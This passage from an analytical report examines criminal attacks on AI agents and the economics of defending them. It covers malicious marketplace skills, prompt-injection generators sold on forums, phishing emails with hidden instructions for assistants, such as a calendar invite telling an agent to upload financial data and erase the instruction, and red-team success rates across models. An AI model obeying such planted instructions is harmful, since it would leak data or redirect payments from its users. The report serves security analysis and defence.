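The number of malicious skills ESET found rose fivefold from March to May, but the number it scanned rose about fifteenfold, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%. ESET may have scanned the riskier repositories first, in which case the fall is weak evidence about criminals' behaviour.

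ESET's count also combines attacks on agents with attacks that use them. Some of the malicious skills teach an agent to break into company networks and steal passwords, and a hacker would install such a skill on purpose. So fewer than 3,000 of the skills ESET blocked must be meant to harm the people who install them. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) also covers both kinds of attack, with a headline about planted tools and an opening about criminals using agents to carry out attacks.

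ESET did see some signs that attackers are patient. It lists skills that change an agent's behaviour gradually over several interactions before their real purpose appears. It is also concerned that useful skills could turn harmful later. One called Credit Claw lets an agent shop on Amazon and other platforms, and a malicious update could send the goods to an attacker. Buyers of browser extensions exploited the same weakness, which is that an update can make a useful tool harmful.

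The clearest case of one group attacking agents at scale is the ClawHavoc campaign. Xcitium's *OpenClaw's Top Skill* describes an audit of ClawHub, a marketplace for skills, in which the firm Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones. ClawHavoc accounted for 335 of them. Without it, the malicious share would have been about 0.2% instead of 12%, so one active group can make it look as if many criminals are attacking a young marketplace. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of 3,984 skills from major marketplaces, confirmed 76 malicious payloads, and at least eight of the malicious skills were still available on ClawHub when the study was published.

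The malicious skills in the ClawHub audit had almost 7,000 downloads in total, or about 20 each, and researchers and automated scanners probably made some of those. Publishing hundreds of skills that few people install takes little money and no reputation. An attacker investing in trust would more likely build or buy one useful skill with many loyal users, then wait before attacking.

### Injection tools for sale

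By the summer, criminals had begun to advertise tools for planting instructions. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes four generators offered on closed forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. They produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for AI systems. Tarre (2026) covered the findings on 30 July in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, and Underhill (2026) did so two weeks later in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Both articles rest on Proofpoint's research, so they are not independent evidence of the trade.

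The calendar tool is the cleverest of the four. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appears in the victim's calendar before they accept it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may read the hidden text even if the victim has opened nothing. The text is an instruction to upload financial data to the attacker and then delete the instruction itself. Other products look less finished. A sample PDF contains an instruction to send every spreadsheet to an email address, but the instruction is in a part of the file that an agent may never process. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental.

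The advertisement shows that a seller hopes for customers, but Proofpoint doesn't report how many the seller has. The price is a small fraction of what Fox Tempest charged for signing malware, which could mean that demand is weak or just that hidden text is easy to generate. A subscriber who copied the $3 licence scam would need 50 payments a month to cover the fee, while one who stole a useful set of company accounts might cover it for years.

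Proofpoint also suggests that more criminals haven't switched to attacking AI systems because deceiving people still works very well, so they have little reason to learn something new. This is speculation, but it fits Becker's account of crime, under which criminals would attack agents only if doing so paid better than phishing. They might therefore ignore agents for years while reliance on them grows, then move quickly once agents become the easier target.

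Security companies have an interest in making threats sound serious. Proofpoint, for example, sells protection against hidden instructions and advertises an efficacy of 99.999%. Its admission that criminals have changed their habits less than many security leaders expected is therefore more credible.

### Phishing emails for two readers

In October, the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that target a person and an AI assistant at once. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a sample that looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain. Its attachment was password-protected, which makes it harder for security software to inspect, and the password was in the message. Even if the recipient ignored the email, hidden text could lead their assistant to present it as legitimate or urgent when summarizing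 the inbox.

Barracuda also describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a priority task for changing a supplier's payment details. The bookkeeper from the earlier examples might be suspicious of such a request in a stranger's email, but she would have less reason to doubt it in a task list from an assistant that has summarised her inbox accurately for a year.

*Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) quotes a software developer who says people have learned to distrust email but "haven’t learned to distrust their AI assistant". The attacker is plainly trying to exploit users' trust in the assistant, as the reliance argument predicts.

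These emails, though, are weak evidence of investment. The criminal was going to send the phishing email anyway, and a hidden paragraph adds almost nothing to the cost, so it is worth including even if it hardly ever works. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Arntz adds that some email tools may never pass the hidden text to the model, depending on how they prepare a message.

### More agents or less checking?

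The evidence from 2026 suggests that criminals are experimenting with attacks on agents and that a few have begun to build tools and websites for these attacks. The amounts involved look small. There is still no sign that attackers repeat attacks that succeed, because the reports on payment pages, tools and emails describe what attackers prepared, not what they earned.

Even if attempts are increasing, less checking by users is only one possible cause. More people use agents, so a malicious page has more potential victims. AI may also have made attacks easier to write. Security companies are also searching harder for attacks, and ESET could block thousands of malicious skills only after it started scanning for them.

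Of the figures here, Google's 32% increase is the least likely to result from extra searching, because the researchers ran the same scan on each snapshot. But the snapshots vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for their size. The figure also covers only three months, ending in February, before most of the cases described here came to light.

Measuring attempts relative to agents' activity would help more than counting the total. If malicious instructions rise by 32% while the number of pages that agents read rises by 50%, attempts per page fall by about 12%, and the growth in agents' activity is enough to explain the increase in malicious instructions. If the number of pages read rises by only 10%, attempts per page rise by 20%, and something else must be contributing. AI providers could count the pages read using their logs.

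To find out whether that something is less checking, researchers would have to compare agents that differ in how well their work is checked. Claude Code allows one such comparison because its default check changed in August 2026 from user approval to a classifier, which had caught many more dangerous commands than users had in Anthropic's experiment. If attackers respond to what gets past the checks, attacks on Claude Code should have fallen relative to attacks on rival products that still depend on user approval. If attackers care only about the number of users, the change should have made little difference. Attackers may need months to notice such a change, and a new model released in the meantime would make the comparison harder to interpret.

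Researchers could also set up decoy mailboxes for invented firms, each with an AI assistant that answers suppliers. They would need many, perhaps several hundred, because most might never attract an attack. Half of the assistants would reply within seconds at any hour, as if nobody were reviewing their work, and the other half would reply only during office hours and after a delay. If criminals came back more often to the fast ones, or asked them for larger sums, that would be direct evidence that they prefer unchecked agents.

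Measuring losses requires data from payment companies. Banks and card networks could record which payments an agent initiated and whether its owner confirmed them, then publish the fraud per $100 spent, much as the European Central Bank does for cards. If fraud rose on agents' payments but not on people's, attackers would be earning more from agents, not just attacking them more often. If it rose mainly on unconfirmed payments, even among payments of similar size, that would be strong evidence that less checking by owners was part of the reason.

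## Do better systems also become harder to attack?

Unchecked agents are worth attacking only if attacks on them still work. In the profit formula, the attacker's takings are proportional to both s, the attack success rate, and 1 − v, the share of results that users don't check. If users check so much less that 1 − v doubles, but developers cut s by 90%, the takings fall by 80%, and the system becomes a worse target even though people trust it more. This is the main objection to the idea that reliable AI attracts attacks, and tests from 2026 give it considerable support.

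### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to hijack coding agents with indirect prompt injections. Anthropic commissioned the work and published it alongside its experiment on human reviewers. The firm ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. Outside a test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making a fraudulent payment.

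None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's coding agent, succeeded 5.83% of the time when Codex reviewed actions automatically and 19.03% when the model had full access.

The Claude models resisted almost as well without auto mode, so it could prevent few additional attacks. With all permission checks off, their average attack success rate was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each model faced all 720.

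A system that scores zero may also have a small weakness. If attackers could hijack a system once in 1,000 attempts on average, all 720 attempts would still fail about 49% of the time. At four in 1,000, they would all fail about 6% of the time. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but ten runs of the same scenario give a tester less information than ten different scenarios would.

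### Attacks built for another model

Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results, and it is hard to say whom this favoured. Attacks that fool one Claude model might carry over better to its successors than to a rival's model, but Anthropic may have trained the successors to resist the weaknesses that the attacks exploited. Criminals would practise on the product their intended victims use, whether Codex or Claude Code. Success rates would probably rise for both, and the gap between them could shrink or grow.

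In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic warns that one set of results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable with the others, because people had attacked Gemini while creating the test.

The comparison with OpenAI has other weaknesses. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser with its own software, so the comparison didn't test the safeguards in either company's browser products. OpenAI also released a new version of its automatic reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

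Simon Willison responded the next day that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but that he wanted more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection. He doubted that any version of it could catch a malicious software package whose installation looked like an ordinary step in a project. He still preferred to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

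Evidence for this caution appeared less than three weeks later. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger built an attack specifically for auto mode. Rehberger says the attack works about 80% of the time. It does not directly contradict the Trajectory Labs result. As a reader pointed out to Willison, the model never obeys a planted instruction, so the attack isn't a prompt injection in the usual sense, but it still lets the attacker take over the user's computer.

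Separating the user's wishes from a stranger's text is much harder when the user gives the agent that text as its task. Programmers often give a coding agent an "issue", a written description of a bug or a requested change, and tell it to do what the issue asks. *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests* (Vaughan, 2026) describes another study, by Singh, Yang and Chen, that put malicious requests in the issues themselves. Over 4,176 runs on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, 66.5% of the requests got past every safeguard.

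### What repeated attempts can achieve

An attacker usually gets more than one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who had to write 1,000 convincing letters by hand might not bother, but an attacker whose web page is read by 1,000 agents gets 1,000 attempts with no further work.

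The assumption of independence can be checked against published tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs a widely used benchmark of indirect prompt injections. The benchmark grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Anthropic's card gives results for 1,130 of the attacks. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, come from an earlier Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate.

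| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier test) | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Repeated attempts help attackers in every row, but less than the formula predicts, likely because attacks succeed within a few tries in some scenarios and almost never in others. An attacker who has failed 50 times against one agent is therefore probably facing a hard case, so the 63% figure is a better guide to a page that reaches many different agents than to repeated attacks on one.

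Anthropic's card also reports a harder test, in which attacking software refined its attempts on 40 coding scenarios and had 200 tries at each. Only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Scanning incoming material for planted instructions lowered these figures to 0.18% and four scenarios.

Which figure matters depends on the attacker. A mass attacker earns money from each success and so cares about the share of attempts that succeed. That share, 0.56%, happens to equal the break-even success rate in the most favourable of the earlier hypothetical cases. A spy who needs to get into a single company only once cares more about the 13 scenarios.

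Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Those limits apply to attacks on a particular firm, but anyone can subscribe to the same coding agent, fail in private as often as necessary, and release only the version that works. The provider could spot these attempts in its logs, although they may look much like legitimate security research. The attacking software had also been trained against earlier models, so it was not fully tuned to Opus 5.

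### How fast robustness has improved

Attack success rates have fallen quickly from one model to the next. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. Within 200 attempts, attackers broke 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and eight scenarios out of 14. Anthropic's July test of the same kind of work also used 14 scenarios and 200 attempts, and attackers broke only one scenario against Opus 5, with or without safeguards. If the attacking software was about as strong in both tests, that is a large improvement in five months.

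The gains for browsing were large too. Anthropic gave each model 129 web tasks containing attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. Auto mode lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.08%, a single success, and the rate for Opus 5 to zero. This is much better evidence for auto mode than the Trajectory Labs test, because many attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards.

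The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws a hopeful conclusion from that zero. But the underlying model still fell for about one attack in 27, so the result depends on safeguards that someone could study and attack separately, as Rehberger did with coding. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it included. It also warned that the newer model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

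OpenAI reports rapid progress as well. In August, indirect attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model resisted 99.79% of attacks in these tests. The attacks therefore succeeded 0.21% of the time, about one-eighteenth of the rate against GPT-5.6 Sol.

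Gray Swan's tests showed a smaller gain. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra, about a threefold improvement. Measuring success over 15 attempts makes the gain look slightly smaller than it would per attempt, but that explains little of the difference between the tests. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the test with the larger gain used attacks much like those in Astra's training. Criminals' attacks will be less similar to the ones used in training.

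These figures can't rank OpenAI's model against Anthropic's, because Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% come from different sets of attacks. Sol scored 20.0% on the set in Anthropic's card and 27.0% on the larger set of 1,810 in OpenAI's, though both cards nominally tested the same model on the same company's benchmark.

#### Does capability bring robustness?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are harder to attack. If they always were, the objection would be very strong, because the same progress that makes people stop checking would also protect them. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers hijacked Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the smaller Terra and 43.9% for Luna. In OpenAI's own tests the order was reversed, with Luna the most robust at 2.94% and Sol the least at 3.77%.

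A model can evidently become much better at its work without becoming equally hard to attack. In Anthropic's browsing test, attacks without safeguards in place succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, but only 0.93% of the time against the less capable Sonnet 5. However, Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 when operating a computer through its screen.

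Training models specifically to resist attacks seems to matter more. Both companies attack their own models and use what they find to strengthen the next version. That takes continued spending, which a developer could cut without users noticing any change in ordinary answers.

### What it costs to find a working attack

Lower success rates raise the attacker's costs. At 3.77%, an attacker needs about 27 attempts for each success, and at 0.21% about 476. In an invented example where a person writes each attempt for $1, the cost per success rises from $27 to $476. If software produces each attempt for five cents instead, 476 attempts cost about $24, so the lower price cancels the 18-fold improvement in robustness.

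Defenders already have automation of this kind. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes software that writes a malicious email, observes how an AI agent responds, and revises the email until the attack succeeds. Google makes these attacks as strong as it can, because resisting weak attacks is little evidence that an agent is secure.

Defenders can benefit more from such software than attackers do. Before releasing a model, a developer can run the software with full access to the model's internal scores and train the model against every attack that succeeds. Gavish describes how Google turns each newly discovered attack into many variants for training and testing, and how quick changes to settings can block an attack before retraining is finished. Even so, Gavish doesn't expect Google to solve the problem permanently.

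#### Bounties and exploit prices

Rewards for reporting flaws give a rough public price for a working attack. In October 2025, Google offered up to $20,000 to anyone who could make one of its main AI products take a harmful action, or $30,000 with bonuses for quality and novelty. OpenAI raised its top reward for security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, but that maximum was for exceptional flaws of any kind, not specifically prompt injection.

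A $20,000 reward competes reasonably well with small-scale crime. A thief who gains $200 from each hijacked agent would need 100 thefts to match it, and would risk arrest. For a method that works on thousands of agents, the reward is much too small to attract someone willing to break the law, so it mainly attracts people who would not have sold the attack to criminals anyway.

Brokers pay far more for secret flaws that give access to phones. Crowdfense, a company that sells such flaws to governments, offered up to $3 million for a way into an iPhone in 2019 and $5 million to $7 million in 2024. Its 2024 list covered phones, browsers and messaging apps, but not AI agents. The closest equivalent for agents is the $150-a-month generator that Proofpoint found on criminal forums, which produces text that might work rather than a proven method.

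As with code-signing certificates, a rising price can reflect stronger defences or greater demand, but the number of sales helps to tell them apart. Suppose a broker buys ten working attacks on an AI agent in one year for $50,000 each, and the next year pays $200,000 each but finds only two. Attacks have become harder to find, which suggests that defences improved. If the broker instead buys 30 at the new price, buyers must want them more, perhaps because agents now control more money. If both changes happen at once, the price may rise sharply while the number sold hardly changes. The prices of attacks on phones are ambiguous for this reason, since phones became both harder to break into and more valuable to spy on.

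Bounties are even harder to interpret because the company that pays them also decides how large they are. It may raise a reward because nobody has claimed it, because its product has become more important, or because it wants publicity. How long a reward stays unclaimed is a better sign of robustness. If skilled researchers value their time at $1,000 a day and a well-publicised $20,000 reward attracts no valid claim for a year, they presumably expect a working attack to take more than 20 days. Anthropic has run bounties in which people attack its newest model directly, but it was still preparing the one for Opus 5 when it published its July results.

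### Which has moved faster?

In leading coding agents, robustness to attack has almost certainly improved faster than human checking has declined. In Anthropic's adaptive coding test, the attack success rate fell roughly 13-fold, from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. Anthropic's testers had stopped so few dangerous commands that ending human checks altogether would increase an attacker's gains by only about 16%. Auto mode then strengthened the checks, and in October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps on individual and team plans.

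Exposure includes not just checking but also how many agents an attacker can reach, how well they complete the attacker's task and what they have access to. Together, these would have to grow almost 11-fold to cancel the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. That seems unlikely within a few months, though nobody has published the figures needed to confirm it. Gray Swan's threefold gain for OpenAI's model would be easier to cancel, since that would take twice as many agents, each with access to one and a half times as much money.

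The average user is also less safe than users of the best model. Suppose 90% of agents run on a model that attackers hijack 0.2% of the time, and the other 10% run on one they hijack 5% of the time. The average rate is 0.68%, and about three-quarters of successful attacks hit the weaker group. Criminals don't need to defeat the newest model as long as weaker ones, like the four that paid in Zscaler's test, remain common.

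Most of these tests measure whether an attacker can make an agent do something harmful, such as leak a file. They provide little evidence about whether an attacker can corrupt an assistant's answers. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the three models that withstood all 720 attempts, often repeated false claims, sometimes as fact, in the Global Disinformation Index's test of data voids. The large gains against prompt injection may therefore have done very little to protect people who rely on an assistant's advice.

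## How much should safeguard effort rise with reliance, and who should pay?

A firm that lets an AI agent handle more of its money has to decide how much more to spend on safeguards. Under Davies's rule for fraud checks, which also applies here, the firm stops when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) had already turned this rule into a model of security spending, which many later studies have built on.

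### The Gordon–Loeb model

Suppose a successful attack would cost the firm L, and the chance of one is p if the firm spends nothing on extra security. This p is the chance that somebody attacks multiplied by the chance that the attack works. Spending makes attacks less likely to work, but each dollar helps less than the one before. In a simple version of the model, spending z dollars lowers the chance of a successful attack to

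p / (αz + 1)

where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If α is 0.0001, the first $10,000 halves the chance, and halving it again takes another $20,000. The firm wants to minimise its spending plus the expected loss that remains:

z + pL / (αz + 1)

The total is lowest when the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of loss, which gives

z* = (√(pαL) − 1) / α

If a firm's agent could lose it $1 million and p is 0.1, the best amount to spend on safeguards is about $21,600. If the agent does well and the firm gives it more to do, a successful attack could cost $4 million. If attackers also take more interest, p might rise to 0.4.

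| Invented case | L | p | Best spending | Chance of a successful attack after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1 million | 0.1 | $21,600 | 3.2% |
| More at stake | $4 million | 0.1 | $53,200 | 1.6% |
| More at stake, more attackers | $4 million | 0.4 | $116,500 | 3.2% |

With more at stake and more attackers, the expected loss before any spending is 16 times as high, but the best budget is only about five times as high, because each additional bit of protection costs more than the last.

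Gordon and Loeb treat the chance that somebody attacks as fixed. A firm that did the same would account for having more to lose but not for being a more attractive target, so it would spend $53,200 instead of $116,500. If attackers did take more interest, the smaller budget would leave the firm about $63,200 worse off on average. If they didn't, the larger budget would waste about $31,600. A firm choosing between these two budgets should therefore pick the larger one if it thinks attackers have more than a one-in-three chance of taking more interest.

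#### Is there a maximum?

With this formula, the best budget never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb studied two broad classes of formula and found that the best budget stayed below about 37% of the expected loss in both. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2007), where the model comes from, says spending more than that is generally uneconomical.

The limit doesn't always hold, though. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that meet all of the model's original assumptions but justify spending up to half of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical assumption allows cases that justify spending nearly all of it. Willemson started from threats that a firm can remove completely if it spends enough. For example, if $90,000 would remove a $100,000 expected loss, and smaller sums would remove proportionally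 less, the firm should spend the $90,000.

The most vulnerable system doesn't always warrant the most security spending. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with $400,000 at stake, extra security is worth buying only if attacks would otherwise succeed between about 10% and 70% of the time. Above that range, a reasonable budget reduces the risk too little to be worth spending. If attackers can hijack an agent almost every time, its owner would probably do better to replace the model or restrict its access than to add filters.

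The model does not cover losses large enough to ruin a firm, which a cautious owner would spend more to prevent. It also does not cover a single defence that protects many systems with linked risks, as when one company's model runs millions of agents.

Nobody seems to have published a value of α for AI agents, so the dollar figures are only illustrations. Google already does part of the work needed to estimate one. According to Gavish, it simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with a particular defence on and then off. Comparing the difference in results with the cost of the defence would show roughly how much protection the money bought.

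### How low does the attack success rate need to be?

A developer can also aim to make attacks unprofitable by keeping the attack success rate below the break-even rate. If an attacker can reach twice as many agents, and twice the share of their actions goes unchecked, the same attack earns four times as much, so the break-even rate falls to a quarter of what it was. In the earlier example with capable agents and light checking, it would fall from 0.56% to 0.14%.

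This is a stricter standard than the spending rule. When the expected loss quadruples and p stays at 0.1, the best budget rises from $21,600 to $53,200, which only halves the chance of a successful attack. If the attacker's gain from each success has also quadrupled, an attempt is worth twice as much as before. So a firm that treats the threat as fixed can become a more attractive target even as its security budget grows and its test results improve. Cutting the chance of success to a quarter of its original level would take about $116,500, the same sum the firm should spend if attackers had already responded.

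Willemson notes that the original model ignores how security raises the attacker's costs. This effect could make some spending unusually valuable. Reducing the success rate from 0.2% to just under 0.14% might end a mass campaign, while further reductions would do little more against the same attacker. But developers can only guess at attackers' costs and gains, so they would need a wide safety margin. Making attacks unprofitable also doesn't work against attackers, such as governments, that aren't trying to make money.

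### What each safeguard changes

Different safeguards reduce different parts of the attacker's profit. In the table, as in the profit formula, v is the chance that a check stops an attack, G is the gain from each success, and K is the cost of attacking.

| Safeguard | Effect on the attacker | Main cost | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Raises v | Computing and blocked honest actions | Users look less, and attackers can study the filter |
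| Easier verification for users | Raises v | Design work and some user time | Confidence may rise more than accuracy |
| Random audits and planted tests | Raises v | Staff time | Staff may mistake a real attack for a test |
| Spending caps | Lowers G | Blocked honest purchases | Attackers keep each theft below the cap |
| Delays and reversible actions | Raises v and lowers G | Slower work | Attackers and bargain hunters move to irreversible payments |
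| Pursuit of attackers | Raises K | Investigators and lawyers | Users may check less |

Automated checks cost a lot to build but very little per action, so they suit large providers. Visa reports investing $3 billion in AI and data infrastructure over a decade and analysing more than 200 billion transactions a year. That averages $300 million a year, or about 0.15 cents per transaction. Automated checks can also be far more effective than people. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands.

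Making an agent's work easier for users to check also lowers the attack rate they will tolerate, because in the inspection game that rate depends on how much effort a check takes. For example, software could show a supplier's bank details on file next to those on a new invoice, so that the bookkeeper could compare them in seconds using information the attacker doesn't control.

Random audits and planted tests can measure how well a firm's checks work, which is otherwise hard to do. A firm could plant 50 harmless fake attacks among its agent's outputs and count how many its staff catch. If they caught 30, their true detection rate would probably be between about 46% and 74%. Planted tests also make bad outputs less rare, which might help reviewers stay alert, although people's tendency to miss rare targets (the low-prevalence effect) has been hard to reduce.

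Spending caps work even if an attacker fully controls the agent. In Visa's example, a user tells an agent to buy shoes for no more than $100, and Visa's network checks each purchase against such limits. The $3 licence that Zscaler found would fit under almost any per-purchase cap, so users also need a cap on total daily spending. Restricting an agent's abilities makes it less useful, however, because, as Rescorla explains, the same abilities make it both useful and dangerous.

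Delaying a payment gives a firm time to check it, and the firm can limit delays to unusual cases. For example, it might hold payments to new recipients for a day but send payments to established suppliers at once. If a check fails, the firm can still recover the money if the payment is reversible. Some payment systems for agents offer neither delays nor reversals. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay websites in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. These payments settle instantly, and the payer has no right to reverse them.

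Agents might choose payment systems with weaker protections even without an attacker's influence. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains that card networks fund their protections through merchant fees. An agent told to find the lowest price may therefore avoid cards. The user would save a little on each purchase but discover only after a theft which protections they had lost.

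Pursuing attackers can shut down a whole operation for a while, as Microsoft did with Fox Tempest. But heavier penalties may just lead people to check less, as in Tsebelis's version of the inspection game.

#### When a safeguard makes people check less

People may also relax when they know that a filter is protecting them, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did when they knew they had better AI.

Suppose users catch 40% of attacks, and their provider adds a filter that catches half. If users keep checking and the filter also catches half of the attacks they miss, the share of attacks that gets through falls from 60% to 30%. If users stop checking, it falls only to 50%. If they stop checking and the filter catches just 30% of attacks, the share rises to 70%, so users would have been safer without the filter.

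This is a serious risk only where users' checks work. Anthropic's testers caught so few dangerous commands that most filters would be an improvement even if everyone stopped reading the prompts. A firm whose staff call suppliers to confirm new bank details would lose much more protection if they stopped. It should probably keep those calls when it installs a filter, and cut routine approvals instead.

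### Why developers may spend too little

Developers largely decide how robust an AI system is, but users may bear most of the loss when it fails. Ross Anderson's comparison of American and British banks showed that the banks that could leave losses with their customers grew careless. In the same paper, he argues that buyers often can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they won't pay more for security. Buyers of AI systems have the same difficulty, because they can infer little about a system's robustness from its reliability.

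Under the spending formula, with $4 million at stake and p at 0.4, the best budget is $116,500 if the developer bears the whole loss. If it bears only 10%, it would spend $30,000, and the chance of a successful attack would be 10% instead of 3.2%. If it bears less than about 0.6%, it would spend nothing.

Developers can use contracts to keep their share of losses small. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, OpenAI's terms of use limit its liability to a user to what they paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month and loses $10,000 could recover at most $240, or 2.4% of the loss, though courts may not enforce such limits everywhere. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap its liability at $1,000 and require merchants to cover the cost of claims that others bring over content the merchants supply.

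Besides liability, AI companies have a reputational reason to invest in security, because a well-publicised theft could drive customers away. OpenAI and Anthropic have both greatly reduced attack success rates on their tests. Reputation is a weaker incentive to prevent slanted answers, because users may never notice them.

#### When several companies share the work

An agent's security usually depends on several companies, including the model's developer, the makers of its add-ons and the company that handles its payments. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian analysed what happens when people share responsibility for a system. If its reliability depends on everyone's combined effort, whoever has the most to gain relative to their costs may do all the work while the others free-ride. If it depends on the weakest link, whoever has the least to gain determines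 how reliable the whole system is.

Both problems could affect AI agents. A developer may do less to harden its model if it expects the bank to stop fraudulent payments. The maker of a free add-on may lose almost nothing in an attack, yet one careless update can expose every agent that uses it. FBT Gibbons points out that AI companies that aren't banks generally don't have to follow the rules banks must follow on managing the risks of their models. A bank therefore can't assume that its AI supplier has tested a model as thoroughly as the bank would have to.

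### Who pays now when a hijacked agent loses money?

Banks and courts have little experience with this question, because few people were letting agents buy things in early 2026. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted an American Express executive as saying there had "probably been as many press releases" about agent purchases as actual transactions. For now, the answer depends mostly on rules written for human buyers.

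US law limits what consumers lose to unauthorised payments. Someone who loses a debit card and tells the bank within two business days of noticing is liable for at most $50, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. But a payment is unauthorised only if whoever made it lacked authority, and a user who gives an agent their card details has given it some authority. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) concludes that the user is generally responsible in a dispute with the bank, even if the agent did something the user never intended.

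Other lawyers and bankers are less certain. The Consumer Bankers Association writes only that the usual protection "may not apply", and found that federal regulators and most states had issued no specific guidance. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may have to cover agents' mistakes. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI Agents Raise New Questions Around Liability* quotes testimony in which a representative of the banking group urged Congress and regulators to consider what should happen when an agent makes a payment it wasn't authorised to make.

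Most of this analysis concerns agents that misjudge what their users want. A user whose agent was hijacked has a better argument, which is that the attacker really made the payment and had no authority from anyone. A bank could reply that the user chose to give the agent the card. Regulators haven't settled which view is right.

#### Payments by card

The kind of payment also matters. The table combines Goodwin's and FBT Gibbons's analyses with Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants fight disputed payments. The table shows the most likely outcome in the United States, but the law is not settled.

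| How the agent paid | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Consumer's debit card or bank transfer | The user, if the bank treats the payment as authorised |
| Credit card at an ordinary online checkout | The merchant, if the user wins the dispute |
| Card, through a card network's programme for agents | The bank that issued the card, if it accepts that the payment was fraud |
| Business bank transfer | The business, if its bank followed the agreed security procedure |
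| Stablecoin | The user |

Charging the merchant makes little sense when the merchant is the attacker. A fake shop can disappear before the dispute is over, and the company that processed its card payments then has to absorb the loss. That liability at least gives payment processors a reason to investigate new merchants.

The October 2026 edition of Visa's rules may make it harder for users to recover their money. It makes cardholders responsible for what a registered agent provider does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" (quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*). Visa doesn't explain how banks should apply this when a user reports fraud. Chargeflow found no card-network rule that makes the company running the agent pay.

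American Express promised more in April 2026, when it announced that it would in future protect eligible customers from charges caused by a registered agent's error, provided the agent had sent the company a verified record of what the customer wanted. The announcement doesn't mention hijacked agents, so it is unclear whether "error" includes an agent obeying a criminal.

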